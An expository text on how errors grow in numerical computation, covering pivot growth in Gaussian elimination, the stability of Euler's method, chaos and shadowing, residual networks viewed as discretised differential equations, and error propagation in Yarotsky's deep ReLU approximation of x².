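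This changed the field because it separated the error caused by the method from the sensitivity of the problem. The condition number of A affects only the forward error and does not appear in the bound. Since n and u are known in advance, ρ is the only unknown in the bound, and a program can calculate it from the numbers it has already computed. Wilkinson applied the same approach to many other algorithms.

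### What happens in practice

For one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of normally distributed random numbers, the growth factor under partial pivoting is 19.4, while the worst-case bound is 2⁹⁹⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁰⁰. With the observed growth and the square root of the cubic term, the estimated backward error in fp64 is about 10⁻¹⁰. With the worst-case growth and the full cubic term, it would be about 10²⁹⁴, which is too large to be useful.

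Even 10⁻¹⁰ is usually an overestimate of the error. Urschel solved a system of 1,000 equations with random coefficients of 0 and 1, once in fp64 and once with exact fractions. The fp64 solution had a relative error of 4 × 10⁻¹³ and took a hundredth of a second. The exact solution took almost 40 minutes because the numerators and denominators grew to thousands of bits.

Wilkinson reported that he had never seen growth as large as 16 in a matrix from a real application. In the late 1970s, two developers of the LINPACK software library tried random matrices with 10 to 50 rows and found growth of at most 23. Higham gives 50 as a rough upper limit on the growth seen in practice.

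In 1990 Lloyd Trefethen and Robert Schreiber made the first systematic study of the average case. They generated many kinds of random matrices, applied several pivoting strategies and measured how growth depended on n. Growth was roughly proportional to n^(2/3) under partial pivoting and to √n under *complete pivoting*, which searches all the remaining rows and columns for the largest pivot. They also noticed that the entries of many types of matrix came to resemble normally distributed numbers after a few steps, whatever their initial distribution. Later experiments by Alan Edelman suggested √n for partial pivoting too (Edelman and Urschel, *Some New Results on the Maximum Growth Factor in Gaussian Elimination*).

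Safer methods exist, but most users have preferred partial pivoting because it is faster. QR factorisation needs about twice as many operations. Complete pivoting has a far lower worst case (Wilkinson's bound for n = 1,000 is just under ten million), but its searches take a number of comparisons proportional to n³, compared with n² for partial pivoting.

### Where exponential growth does occur

Trefethen knows of only three reports of instability in practical problems. Stephen Wright published one in 1993, on differential equations with conditions at both ends of an interval, and Leslie Foster published another in 1994, on an integral equation from population dynamics. For certain parameter values, elimination makes no swaps on the matrices from these problems, and the last few columns grow exponentially, much as in Wilkinson's matrix. In Wright's example the growth approaches 2^(n/2), so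 about a hundred equations are enough to lose all the digits of fp64 precision.

Wright's matrices are also mostly zeros, with at most three non-zero entries per row. Shah and Urschel (2026) prove in *Entry growth in Gaussian elimination* that growth can be large even in matrices this sparse. The growth factor never exceeds 2 when each row and column has at most two non-zero entries, but it can reach 1.618ⁿ⁻¹ when the limit is three. They also prove that every solvable system has some order of its rows for which growth is at most roughly proportional to n². However, finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

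Many of the matrices with the largest growth lose most of it when they are changed slightly. *On a Perturbation Analysis of Higham Squared Maximum Gaussian Elimination Growth Matrices* (Edelman, Urschel and Zhu, 2024) describes them as lying on a ridge that is easy to fall off. In a 100 × 100 matrix with maximal growth, the last pivot is 6 × 10²⁹. Changing one particular entry in the first row by 10⁻⁸ reduces it to at most about 4 × 10⁸. Wilkinson's own matrix is less sensitive, and changes to most of its upper left part have almost no effect. Rounding errors don't reliably prevent the loss of accuracy either, because Trefethen's 50 × 50 example still loses its accurate digits after random changes of size 10⁻¹⁴.

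### Theorems about random matrices

Higham wrote in 2011 that it was still not well understood why growth is small in practice. Trefethen had by then conjectured from experiments that, for n × n matrices with independent, normally distributed entries, the probability that growth exceeds n^α, for any fixed α > 1/2, falls faster than any power of 1/n as n increases. He later offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

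In 2004 Arvind Sankar proved that growth rarely exceeds a quantity of the form n^(c log n). *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting* (Huang and Tikhomirov, 2022) lowered this bound to a fixed power of n, though the exponent is large and unspecified. The result also covers elimination in floating point and implies that the number of bits lost to rounding is usually at most proportional to log n.

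Trefethen's own partial result, written in 2015 and released in 2026, concerns only the corner entry, but it helps explain why large growth is so rare. The corner entry is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last column of A. Those numbers are still random because no earlier pivot choice depended on them, so the corner entry can be very large only if some of the weights are. Apart from the reordering of rows, the weights form a vector with a random direction, rescaled so that the last one equals 1. A weight can therefore be huge only if the vector's last entry was tiny before rescaling. But partial pivoting limits the weights, counted from the end, to 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so if the last entry is tiny, a whole run of entries before it must be tiny too. Such a long run is extremely improbable, since even one tiny entry is fairly unlikely.

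Urschel proved the full conjecture in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices* (October 2026). The proof began as a human sketch for entries near the bottom right corner, and work with two ChatGPT models extended it to all entries. It uses only one benefit of partial pivoting, the limit on the multipliers, and otherwise shows that choosing pivots greedily does little harm. Urschel also found that without pivoting, growth for the same matrices is typically proportional to n^(3/2), which gives a median of about 17,000 for n = 1,000, and that much larger values are fairly common.

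A month later, Spielman and Yu (2026) proved in *Large Growth Happens* that, for large matrices, the probability of a growth factor ρ falls roughly as in a log-normal distribution as ρ increases. This is slower than the exponential decline that Trefethen and Schreiber, among others, had inferred from experiments, which could not reach far enough into the tail to reveal its shape. The probabilities are still far too small to matter to anyone solving equations.

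So the question is settled for only one kind of random matrix, and only for large n, since Urschel's theorem includes constants of unknown size. Matrices from applications are not random, and they could in principle fall in the dangerous region unusually often, as Wright's do. Trefethen thinks this cannot be common, because people have solved trillions of systems from thousands of applications and could hardly have missed the dangerous region so consistently unless it were very small. The argument is persuasive but statistical, and Trefethen notes that a mechanical explanation of why growth stays small is still missing.

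Growth of 19.4 over 999 steps is an average factor of 1.003 per step, compared with a possible factor of 2. To reach 2 every time, the largest entries must line up with the right signs at every step, and pivoting must never swap rows in a way that reduces the growth. Wilkinson's matrix reaches the bound for partial pivoting, so the bound cannot be improved, but it can still be a poor guide to typical inputs. In practice, a program can check a particular case by measuring the growth factor, or by substituting x̂ back into the equations and using the discrepancy to correct the answer, as iterative refinement does. Worst-case bounds for transformers also multiply one factor per layer, and only measurements on real inputs can show how close the actual growth comes to that product.

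## Differential equations solved step by step, and residual networks read the same way

A differential equation can be solved numerically in any number of steps, whereas in Gaussian elimination the number of equations fixes the number of steps. Taking more steps makes the error in each one smaller. Most of the error here is approximation error, because each step replaces a piece of the solution curve with a straight line. A residual layer has the same form as one of these steps, and since 2017 researchers have asked whether a deep residual network is solving a differential equation.

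### Euler's method

A differential equation y′ = f(t, y) gives the rate at which y changes for every time t and value y. Given a starting value, the task is to find y at a later time T. Euler's method follows the current slope for a short time h, computes the new slope and repeats:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(tₙ, yₙ)

The solution of y′ = y with y(0) = 1 reaches e, or about 2.718, at t = 1. Ten steps of 0.1 multiply the starting value by 1.1 ten times, which gives 2.594, an error of 0.125. Halving the step roughly halves the error, to 0.065 with twenty steps and 0.033 with forty.

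The recurrence from the first section explains this pattern. For the local error, suppose a step starts from the exact value. By Taylor's theorem, the straight line misses the curve by at most Ch²/2, where C is the largest size of the second derivative y″. For the amplification factor, compare two Euler steps that start from different values y and z. Their new distance is at most |y − z| + h|f(t, y) − f(t, z)|. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to y, this is at most (1 + hL)|y − z|. So

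Eₙ ≤ (1 + hL) Eₙ₋₁ + Ch²/2

Starting from zero error and adding up the geometric series gives

Eₙ ≤ (Ch/2L) × ((1 + hL)ⁿ − 1)

Since 1 + hL is never larger than e^(hL), and n steps of length h cover the time T, the error at time T is at most

(Ch/2L) × (e^(LT) − 1)

The local error contains h², but the final bound contains only h, because there are T/h steps. In the example, L is 1 and C is e, so the bound for ten steps is 0.23, about twice the actual error.

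Smaller steps don't remove the exponential. Halving h brings each factor closer to 1 but doubles the number of factors, so their product stays near e^(LT). For y′ = Ly, exact solutions that start close together do separate by that factor. For y′ = −Ly, the solutions approach each other, but the Lipschitz constant is still L because it depends only on the size of a difference, not its sign. With L = 50 and T = 1, the bound for this second equation contains a growth factor of 5 × 10²¹ that doesn't occur in the exact solutions.

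As with the slope estimate in the first section, rounding adds an error proportional to u/h, which limits how small the step should be. In bfloat16, for values and second derivatives around 1, the bound on the combined error is smallest when h is about 0.09, so taking more than about eleven steps per unit of time raises the bound.

### Stability is separate from accuracy

Every solution of y′ = −50y decays quickly towards zero. An Euler step multiplies the current value by 1 − 50h, and it multiplies any error in that value by the same factor. Starting from 1, the method gives these values at t = 1:

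| Step h | Factor per step | Computed value at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.5 | 3,325 |
| 0.04 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.025 | −0.25 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Exact solution | | 2 × 10⁻²² |

With a step of 0.05, the computed values grow although the true ones shrink. Errors die out for any step below 0.04, so the method is stable, but it isn't necessarily accurate. With a step of 0.025, the computed value changes sign at every step, which the exact solution never does. With a step of 0.01, each step multiplies the computed value by 0.5, while the exact solution is multiplied by 0.61 over the same time.

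A calculation can also be unstable when its local error is zero. The equation y′ = −50(y − 1) has the constant solution y = 1. Its slope is zero, so an Euler step of any length follows it exactly. But with a step of 0.05, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and reaches size 1 after 91 steps, or about 4.5 units of time.

The implicit version of Euler's method uses the slope at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For y′ = −50y, it multiplies the error at each step by 1/(1 + 50h), which is below 1 for every step size and equals 0.29 for a step of 0.05. Its local error is about as large as that of the ordinary method. However, the new value appears on both sides of the formula, so the program has to solve an equation at each step. Implicit methods are the usual choice for *stiff* problems, in which a fast-decaying part of the solution forces an ordinary method to keep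 taking tiny steps long after that part has vanished.

Two conditions guarantee that the error at a fixed time T goes to zero as the step size h shrinks. *Consistency* requires the local error to shrink faster than h, so that the sum of T/h local errors still goes to zero. *Stability*, in the sense needed here, requires the total amplification over the time T to stay below a limit that does not depend on h. The accumulated error is at most the sum of the local errors times that limit, so it also goes to zero. Numerical analysts summarise this as "consistency plus stability gives convergence". Euler's method meets both conditions, with e^(LT) as the limit, so it converges even for y′ = −50y. However, a step of 0.05 is still too long for this guarantee to help.

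Consistency alone is not enough. The method

yₙ₊₁ = −4yₙ + 5yₙ₋₁ + h(4fₙ + 2fₙ₋₁)

uses the two previous values and their slopes, and its local error is proportional to h⁴, far better than Euler's h². But one component of any error grows by a factor of about −5 at each step. Over one unit of time, ten steps amplify it about ten million times and twenty steps about 10¹⁴ times, so smaller steps make the result worse.

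### Chaos and shadowing

In some equations the exact solutions themselves separate exponentially. The best-known example is a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − (8/3)z

Solutions of the Lorenz system stay within a bounded region, but typical ones never settle down or repeat. The *Lyapunov exponent* λ is the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows along a solution, so an error of size ε becomes about εe^(λt) after time t. A system has one exponent per dimension, and the largest one dominates. For the Lorenz system, the largest is about 0.9. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of one fp64 rounding error, therefore reaches order one when e^(0.9t) = 10¹⁶, after about 41 units of time.

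Each additional correct digit in the initial condition extends the forecast by only 2.6 units of time. A better solver can't avoid this, because the problem's condition number grows with the forecast length T like e^(0.9T).

The bound for Euler's method is much more pessimistic still. The Lipschitz constant exceeds 25 in parts of the region, and with L = 25 the factor e^(LT) passes 10¹⁶ within 1.5 units of time. Actual errors grow more slowly because they keep changing direction, and errors in the same direction can grow in one place and shrink in another.

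After 41 units of time, a computed Lorenz solution is no longer close to the true solution from the same start. It may still be close to the true solution from a slightly different start. This property, *shadowing*, is easiest to see in a chain that doubles a number at every step and makes a rounding error dₙ each time:

yₙ = 2yₙ₋₁ + dₙ

Compared with exact doubling from y₀, the error after N steps can be almost 2ᴺ times the largest rounding error. But suppose the exact chain starts from

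x₀ = y₀ + d₁/2 + d₂/4 + … + d_N/2ᴺ

This shifts the start by less than the largest rounding error and builds every later error into the starting value. At step n the two chains differ only by dₙ₊₁/2 + dₙ₊₂/4 + …, the contributions of errors that have not yet occurred, and this sum is also less than the largest rounding error. The computed chain therefore stays close to an exact one at every step. Wilkinson's analysis of elimination uses the same backward-error idea.

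Old errors fade in the shrinking directions, so they need no such correction. If the stretching and shrinking directions stay clearly separated everywhere, a theorem guarantees that an exact path stays near the computed one for all time. The Lorenz system doesn't fully meet this condition, so one has to verify shadowing for a particular computed path over a limited time.

A nearby true path may also be an unusual one. Suppose a program repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary this only shifts the digits to the left, so floating-point arithmetic does it without rounding error. But an fp64 number between 1/2 and 1 has only 53 binary digits, so the result reaches 0 after at most 53 steps and stays there. For almost every real starting number, the exact path never stops moving. The computed path is therefore exactly right for its starting number but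 useless as an example of typical behaviour. This matters for long simulations used to estimate averages, including some runs of learned weather models.

### Layers as Euler steps

A residual layer turns x into x + f(x), which is one Euler step of size 1 for the equation x′ = f(x). Depth plays the role of time, and f changes with depth because each layer has its own weights.

*Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) traces the idea of reading residual networks as differential equations solved step by step to a 2017 proposal by the mathematician Weinan E. It treats transformer layers as time steps so that an existing method for solving differential equations in parallel can spread the layers over many devices.

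In 2017, Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto proposed using stability theory to design networks. They restricted the weights so that a small change to the input would neither grow strongly nor fade away as it passed through the layers. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) removed the separate layers. In a *neural ODE*, a network computes the slope f, and a standard solver uses it to calculate the output. The solver can adapt its steps to each input and trade accuracy for speed, and training uses the same amount of memory however many steps the solver takes.

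### Halving the step

Halving a solver's step brings its answer closer to the exact solution, which is the target. To try the same with a trained residual network, one keeps the weights and replaces each layer with two updates, each adding half of f at the current point. When the updates are small, this changes the layer's output by about f′(x)f(x)/4, so the effect is slight if both the update and its derivative are small. Repeated halving approaches a limit in which each layer follows its own differential equation exactly for one unit of time. But training fitted the weights to steps of size 1, so there is no general reason for the limit to give better answers.

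Suppose a residual layer adds f(x) = −1.5x to its input, so that it turns x into −0.5x. Two half steps turn x into 0.0625x instead, and as the steps shrink further the result approaches 0.22x. If the network relies on the change of sign, it fails when the layer is split into these smaller steps. Exact solutions of a one-dimensional differential equation never cross, so no such equation could produce the change of sign, which would require the paths from 1 to −0.5 and from −1 to 0.5 to cross.

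Ott, Hennig and colleagues tested this on neural ODEs in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020). They trained networks on two artificial tasks and two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either Euler's method or a more accurate Runge–Kutta method. They then kept the weights and changed the solver. Networks trained with long steps lost accuracy sharply when a more accurate solver replaced the original. On one of the artificial tasks, steps of 1/8 produced paths that crossed, while steps of 1/256 produced smooth ones.

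Each dataset had a critical step size. Networks trained with steps smaller than this kept their accuracy with any solver at least as accurate as the one used in training. The critical step size was larger for the Runge–Kutta method, as its smaller local error would suggest.

When Ott and colleagues used the same solver for training and testing, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. The networks trained with long steps performed just as well, but the solver's error had become part of the function they learned. Passing the test is limited evidence, because stable accuracy shows only that the remaining solver error is too small to change many answers.

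### What a limit in depth requires

Residual networks can approach one common differential equation as they get deeper only if each update shrinks as the number of layers N grows. If each layer computes x + f(x)/N, N layers correspond to N Euler steps of size 1/N, which together cover one unit of time.

Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, bound the distance between such a network and a differential equation that passes smoothly through its layers. The bound is the one derived above for Euler's method, with h = 1/N and T = 1:

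C_N (e^L − 1) / (2NL)

Here C_N also depends on how fast f changes with depth. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, f changes by that amount over a depth of 1/N, so C_N grows in proportion to N. This growth cancels the N in the bound's denominator, so adding layers doesn't reduce the bound.

In one of their examples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and f is the square of the weight. Every layer adds 1/N, so the network adds exactly 1 at any depth. An equation that connects neighbouring weights by straight lines passes through a weight of 0 between layers and adds only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 never closes. (Connecting the values of f instead of the weights would remove the gap here, so the result also depends on which equation one compares the network with.)

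Sander and colleagues also proved that, in networks with linear layers, if the initial loss is small enough and the weights of neighbouring layers start at most a multiple of 1/N apart, they stay that close throughout training. This happens because neighbouring layers receive almost the same gradients. The network then approaches a differential equation with an error proportional to 1/N.

Their experiments include image classifiers that come close to passing the halving test. All blocks within a stage of these networks shared the same weights. When the weights were copied into much deeper networks with correspondingly smaller steps, accuracy stayed above 72% on ImageNet, down from 73.1%, and above 94.5% on CIFAR-10, down from 95.25%.

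Small updates can save memory during training, even when the weights are not smooth. Training normally stores every layer's output, which takes about 22 GiB for one 152-layer image network, while its weights take only 220 MiB. A program can instead reconstruct the outputs by running the Euler steps backwards, with an error proportional to 1/N. The reconstruction failed for a 101-layer network on ImageNet, where the relevant stage had only 23 blocks, but it worked in deeper networks.

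The right scaling depends on how the updates add up. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (Marion, Fermanian and colleagues, 2022) studies networks before training, when the weights are usually random and independent from layer to layer. The updates then behave like the random rounding errors in a long sum, and N of them add up to only about √N times the size of one. Multiplying each update by 1/N makes the total vanish as N grows, so a very deep network returns its input almost unchanged. With a factor much larger than 1/√N, the values explode. A factor of 1/√N gives a useful limit, but it is a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise drives the solution. If the weights instead vary smoothly with depth, neighbouring updates point in similar directions, and a factor of 1/N gives an ordinary differential equation.

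Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, proved that smoothness can survive training in nonlinear networks too. Their theorem requires the factor 1/N, a smooth start and a smooth activation function. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and judged by eye whether the final weights varied smoothly from layer to layer. GELU in this table is a smooth relative of ReLU:

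| Activation | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Of the networks here, only the least accurate behaved like a differential equation. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), an earlier study of trained networks, found at least three ways in which weights change as depth increases, none of which matched the assumptions behind neural ODEs.

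### Limits without smooth weights

More recent theory has weakened the smoothness requirement. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that networks with independent random starting weights and a factor of 1/N also approach an ordinary differential equation during training. Over N layers, the average parts of the updates add up to a fixed size, while the random parts mostly cancel and contribute about 1/√N. Before training, the average part is typically zero, which is why Marion and colleagues found that such a network does almost nothing. Training then gives the layers a common direction. The weights of neighbouring layers can still look unrelated, because only the average of the weights over many layers has to vary smoothly.

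If each layer contains M neurons, the distance from the limit is at most proportional to

1/N + 1/√(NM)

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second comes from using a finite random sample of NM neurons. Even networks with one neuron per layer approach the limit as they get deeper. For layers built from two-layer perceptrons (two weight matrices with an activation function between them), Chizat also worked out that the second term becomes √(D/(NM)), where D is the dimension of the vector that passes through the network.

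Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, removed the condition that D must not grow faster than M. They had considered doing this by grouping layers together but expected it to be difficult, and GPT-6 Astra found the complete argument in one prompt. In the limit they describe where D also grows, training the network becomes ordinary gradient descent on a differential equation with normally distributed starting weights.

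Less of the error reaches the output than these bounds suggest. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, proved that for convex losses and normally distributed starting weights, the output error is at most proportional to

1/N + 1/√(NM) + D/(NM)

up to a logarithmic factor. The final layer reads only a few directions of the D-dimensional vector, and the random part of the error is spread over all of them. With 100 layers and D = M = 1,000, and ignoring the unknown constants, the bound is 0.11 for the internal vector and 0.023 for the output. The distance they use for outputs depends on the loss, so that for a language model, errors in the scores of very unlikely tokens count for little.

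These theorems cover a fixed number of training steps and require learning rates that suit the network's size. They show that a suitably scaled network approaches a limit as its depth grows, but they don't imply that an existing network of a few dozen layers is close to that limit.

### Language models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such an equation in real language models. In the Pythia models, most middle layers turn the residual stream by a small angle, and the average angle is roughly proportional to 1/N, as the differential equation would require. But the updates of neighbouring layers are only weakly correlated, which is hard to reconcile with a residual stream that changes smoothly from layer to layer.

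Liu and colleagues also fitted the losses of about 200 models and found that the part due to limited depth falls roughly as 1/N, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In small test networks that learned to imitate a smooth process, the exponent was near 1 early in training but rose to 3 later. When the process was not smooth, it stayed near 1. They conclude that most layers make similar, noisy corrections whose errors partly average out. These results are evidence against smooth weights, but they don't rule out a limit of Chizat's kind, in which individual layers also fluctuate and only their average follows an equation.

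Lyapunov exponents can also measure how layers amplify errors, although a network has a fixed number of layers, so there is no long-run average to take. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports exponents for Pythia at different points in training, after subtracting the growth of the residual stream. Training made individual layers more sensitive to small changes, but the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most became less aligned. The whole network therefore stretches errors only moderately, and multiplying the layers' worst-case factors would overestimate the growth, as it did for the Lorenz system.

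Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, tried smaller steps directly on trained language models without changing any weights. For Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers, they replaced one full step with two half steps over different ranges of layers and measured average accuracy on 16 tasks:

| Layers with half steps | Average accuracy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
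| None | 55.54% | |
| 4 in the middle | 56.09% | +0.55 |
| 6 in the middle | 54.72% | −0.82 |
| 12 in the middle | 54.91% | −0.63 |
| All 28 | 27.81% | −27.73 |

The gain over four layers is small and comes from the best of several ranges. Some larger models gained more on particular tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, gained 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues argue that the gains arise because a trained block approximates the exact solution of a differential equation, which smaller steps approximate better. Results from their own small demonstration network cast doubt on this. A converging solver's error would fall with smaller steps, but the network's squared error rose from 0.015 with the original steps to 0.36 with two half steps and 1.04 with eight steps of one eighth.

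## A deep network built to compute a square: approximation error and depth

It is hard to say how depth affects a trained network's error, because there is rarely a formula for the function the network should compute. For x², there is one, and Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, chose the weights of a ReLU network by hand so that each additional layer divides the approximation error by four. Some of the network's intermediate values are chaotic, and an error in them can double at every layer, but the output stays accurate.

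### The construction

The network repeatedly applies the *tent function*, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

g(x) = 2x for x ≤ 1/2, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) for x > 1/2

Three ReLU neurons compute the tent function g exactly, as 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2 ReLU(x − 1). Applying g twice gives two narrower tents side by side, because the first g takes every value from 0 to 1 once as it rises and once as it falls. After s applications, the result gₛ is a sawtooth with 2ˢ⁻¹ teeth of height 1.

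To see what this has to do with x², take evenly spaced points on the curve between 0 and 1 and join them with straight lines. Between neighbouring points a and b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). The gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals a quarter of the squared spacing. Halving the spacing from 2¹⁻ˢ to 2⁻ˢ adds these midpoints to the approximation. It lowers the approximation by 4⁻ˢ at each midpoint and leaves it unchanged at the old points. The correction is therefore a sawtooth with teeth of height 4⁻ˢ, which is gₛ(x)/4ˢ. Starting from the single line x, m corrections give

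fₘ(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

with a spacing of 2⁻ᵐ and an error of at most 4⁻ᵐ/4, or 2^(−(2m+2)). For x = 0.3, the tent values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The approximations are 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375 and 0.090625, approaching 0.09.

Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, show that five neurons per layer are enough, including those that carry x and the running total forward. A network with a single hidden layer needs about one neuron for every bend:

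| Compositions m | Straight pieces | Largest error | Neurons in the deep network (at most) | Neurons with one hidden layer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0625 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0039 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00024 | 25 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00000024 | 50 | 1,023 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that depth helps because composing two piecewise linear functions can multiply their numbers of pieces, while adding the functions at most sums those numbers. The error in the approximation's slope shrinks more slowly than the error in its value. After m compositions, the slope can still be off by 2⁻ᵐ, or about 0.001 for m = 10, which matters when a network has to satisfy a differential equation.

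### Errors that double inside and shrink on the way out

Now suppose each application of g has an error of up to d. Training could cause this by leaving the weights slightly off. Rounding alone wouldn't cause it in fp64, because doubling these numbers and subtracting them from 1 are both exact.

The tent's slope is 2 or −2, so each application doubles the error it receives and adds up to d of its own. After s applications the error in gₛ is at most (2ˢ − 1)d. The output formula then divides it by 4ˢ. For d = 0.000001:

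| Compositions s | Largest error in gₛ | Largest effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.000031 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.001 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | about 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

By the twentieth composition the sawtooth value may have no correct digits left. (The tent function's Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.) The total effect on the output is still at most

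d × [(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …)] = d × (1 − 1/3) = 2d/3

An error of d in the first composition can change the output by up to d/2, one in the second by up to d/8, and one in the third by up to d/32. The first composition, whose error is doubled the most times, therefore accounts for three quarters of the bound.

The full error is at most 4^(−(m+1)) + 2d/3. If d is 0.001, five compositions (m = 5) reduce the first term to 0.00024, while the second stays near 0.00067 at any depth. More layers would hardly improve the result, but they wouldn't make it worse.

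Amplification can also ruin the output. *Limitations of neural network training due to numerical instability of backpropagation* (Karner, Kazeev and Petersen, 2023) constructs a network that should return its input x. One path carries x forward unchanged, and another multiplies it by a huge factor. The last two layers add the huge number to x and then subtract it. With 8 layers, 65 neurons per layer and weights of at most 16, the factor is 2⁵⁸. In fp64, x + 2⁵⁸x rounds to 2⁵⁸x, so the network returns 0. Yarotsky's network divides its large internal errors by 4ˢ before they reach the output, whereas this one passes them on at full size. The output error depends on both the amplification inside a network and how later layers use the amplified numbers.

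### The rule for composed approximations

The recurrence from the first section also covers approximation errors. Suppose a network approximates the functions h₁, h₂, …, hₙ one after another. If the approximation of hₖ has a local error of at most εₖ, and Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact function hⱼ, the total error is at most

εₙ + Lₙ εₙ₋₁ + Lₙ Lₙ₋₁ εₙ₋₂ + … + (Lₙ Lₙ₋₁ … L₂) ε₁

Each εₖ must hold for the inputs that the approximate chain produces, which can fall slightly outside the exact chain's range.

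The rule gives far too large a bound when applied layer by layer to the square network. A layer that updates both the sawtooth value and the running total has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for ten compositions is about 1,000d. The bound of 2d/3 comes from treating all the layers after the k-th composition as one function, which multiplies an error from that composition by at most 2/4ᵏ.

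The rule works better for multiplication, which a network can build from squares:

xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2

If x and y lie between 0 and 1 and each square has an error of at most δ, the rule bounds the product's error by 2δ + δ/2 + δ/2 = 3δ. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) uses this formula and notes that the approximate square is never below the true one. The errors in the subtracted squares therefore partly cancel the error in the first square, and the product is at most 2δ too high or δ too low. With ten compositions, the product's error stays below 0.0000005. Yarotsky's version also halves x and y before squaring them. Its error can reach 4δ, but it returns exactly zero when either input is zero.

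The network can multiply several factors between 0 and 1 one at a time, clipping each result to that range. Multiplying by a number no larger than 1 doesn't enlarge an earlier error, so the total error for n factors is at most n − 1 times the maximum error of one multiplication. With factors of up to 2, an error could double at each step.

Products can be combined into polynomials, and polynomials on small cells can approximate any smooth function. For functions of d variables with bounded derivatives up to order n, Yarotsky proved that an error of ε requires a depth proportional to log(1/ε) and about ε^(−d/n) weights, up to a logarithmic factor. With ten variables and two derivatives, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 100,000 times as many weights, so even deep networks need far more weights when there are many variables.

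### Whether training can reach such networks

Karner and colleagues argue that gradient descent in floating-point arithmetic is very unlikely to keep a number of pieces that grows exponentially with depth. They model rounding as random noise that changes each weight update by a small percentage, and they make two main assumptions:

- Most bias updates are either zero or not too close to zero. If N is the number of neurons, the reciprocals of the non-zero updates add up to at most c₀N^ν for some constants c₀ and ν. A neuron whose bias gets no update must be "dead", meaning that it outputs zero for every input.
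- The signal entering each neuron, as a function of the network's input, has a slope of at most 1. Any other fixed limit would also work.

A ReLU neuron adds a bend wherever its incoming signal crosses a threshold set by its bias. Over an input interval of length 1, a signal with a slope of at most 1 rises and falls by at most 1 in total, so it cannot cross every threshold in a range of width w more than 1/w times. If noise places the threshold at random within that range, the neuron will probably add few bends.

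For a network with L layers, a step size of λ and relative noise of ε in the updates, the expected number of pieces along a line of length 1 after one update is at most

1 + 2c₀ L N^ν ln N / (λε)

Under a second theorem, the number of pieces at each later update is below twice this bound with probability at least one half, although c₀ and λ may change during training. The square network, by contrast, has 2^(L−1) pieces.

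In tests on randomly initialised networks, the first part of the first assumption held with ν = 2 and c₀ = 0.1 in about half the cases. Gradients computed in fp32 had relative errors of up to about 0.001, five orders of magnitude larger than the format's precision. With these values and a step size of 0.1, the bound for a squaring network with 12 layers of four neurons is about 200 million pieces, but the network has only 2,048. The construction would first exceed the bound at 34 layers, where its approximation error would be about 3 × 10⁻²¹, far too small to show in fp64. The theorem therefore restricts how the number of pieces can grow with depth, but with these values it hardly constrains the networks anyone would build to compute a square.

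In the training experiments, networks that started from random weights and learned 1 − x²/2 or cos x stayed far below the bound, and the amount of noise had no clear effect. Karner and colleagues then started from the square network, with 12 or 14 layers, and trained it for 200 steps on the almost identical target 0.99999x². They added relative noise of between 0.00005 and 0.005 to every matrix-vector multiplication. The noisier runs lost more of their activation regions, which are at least as numerous as the pieces, but the mean squared error hardly changed.

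The effect on the error is small because the later compositions create most of the pieces but contribute very little to the output. A network that kept only the first five compositions would have a mean squared error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Karner and colleagues conclude only that trained networks must reach their accuracy in a different way, not that they must be less accurate than the theory allows. They expect rounding to be one of several obstacles.

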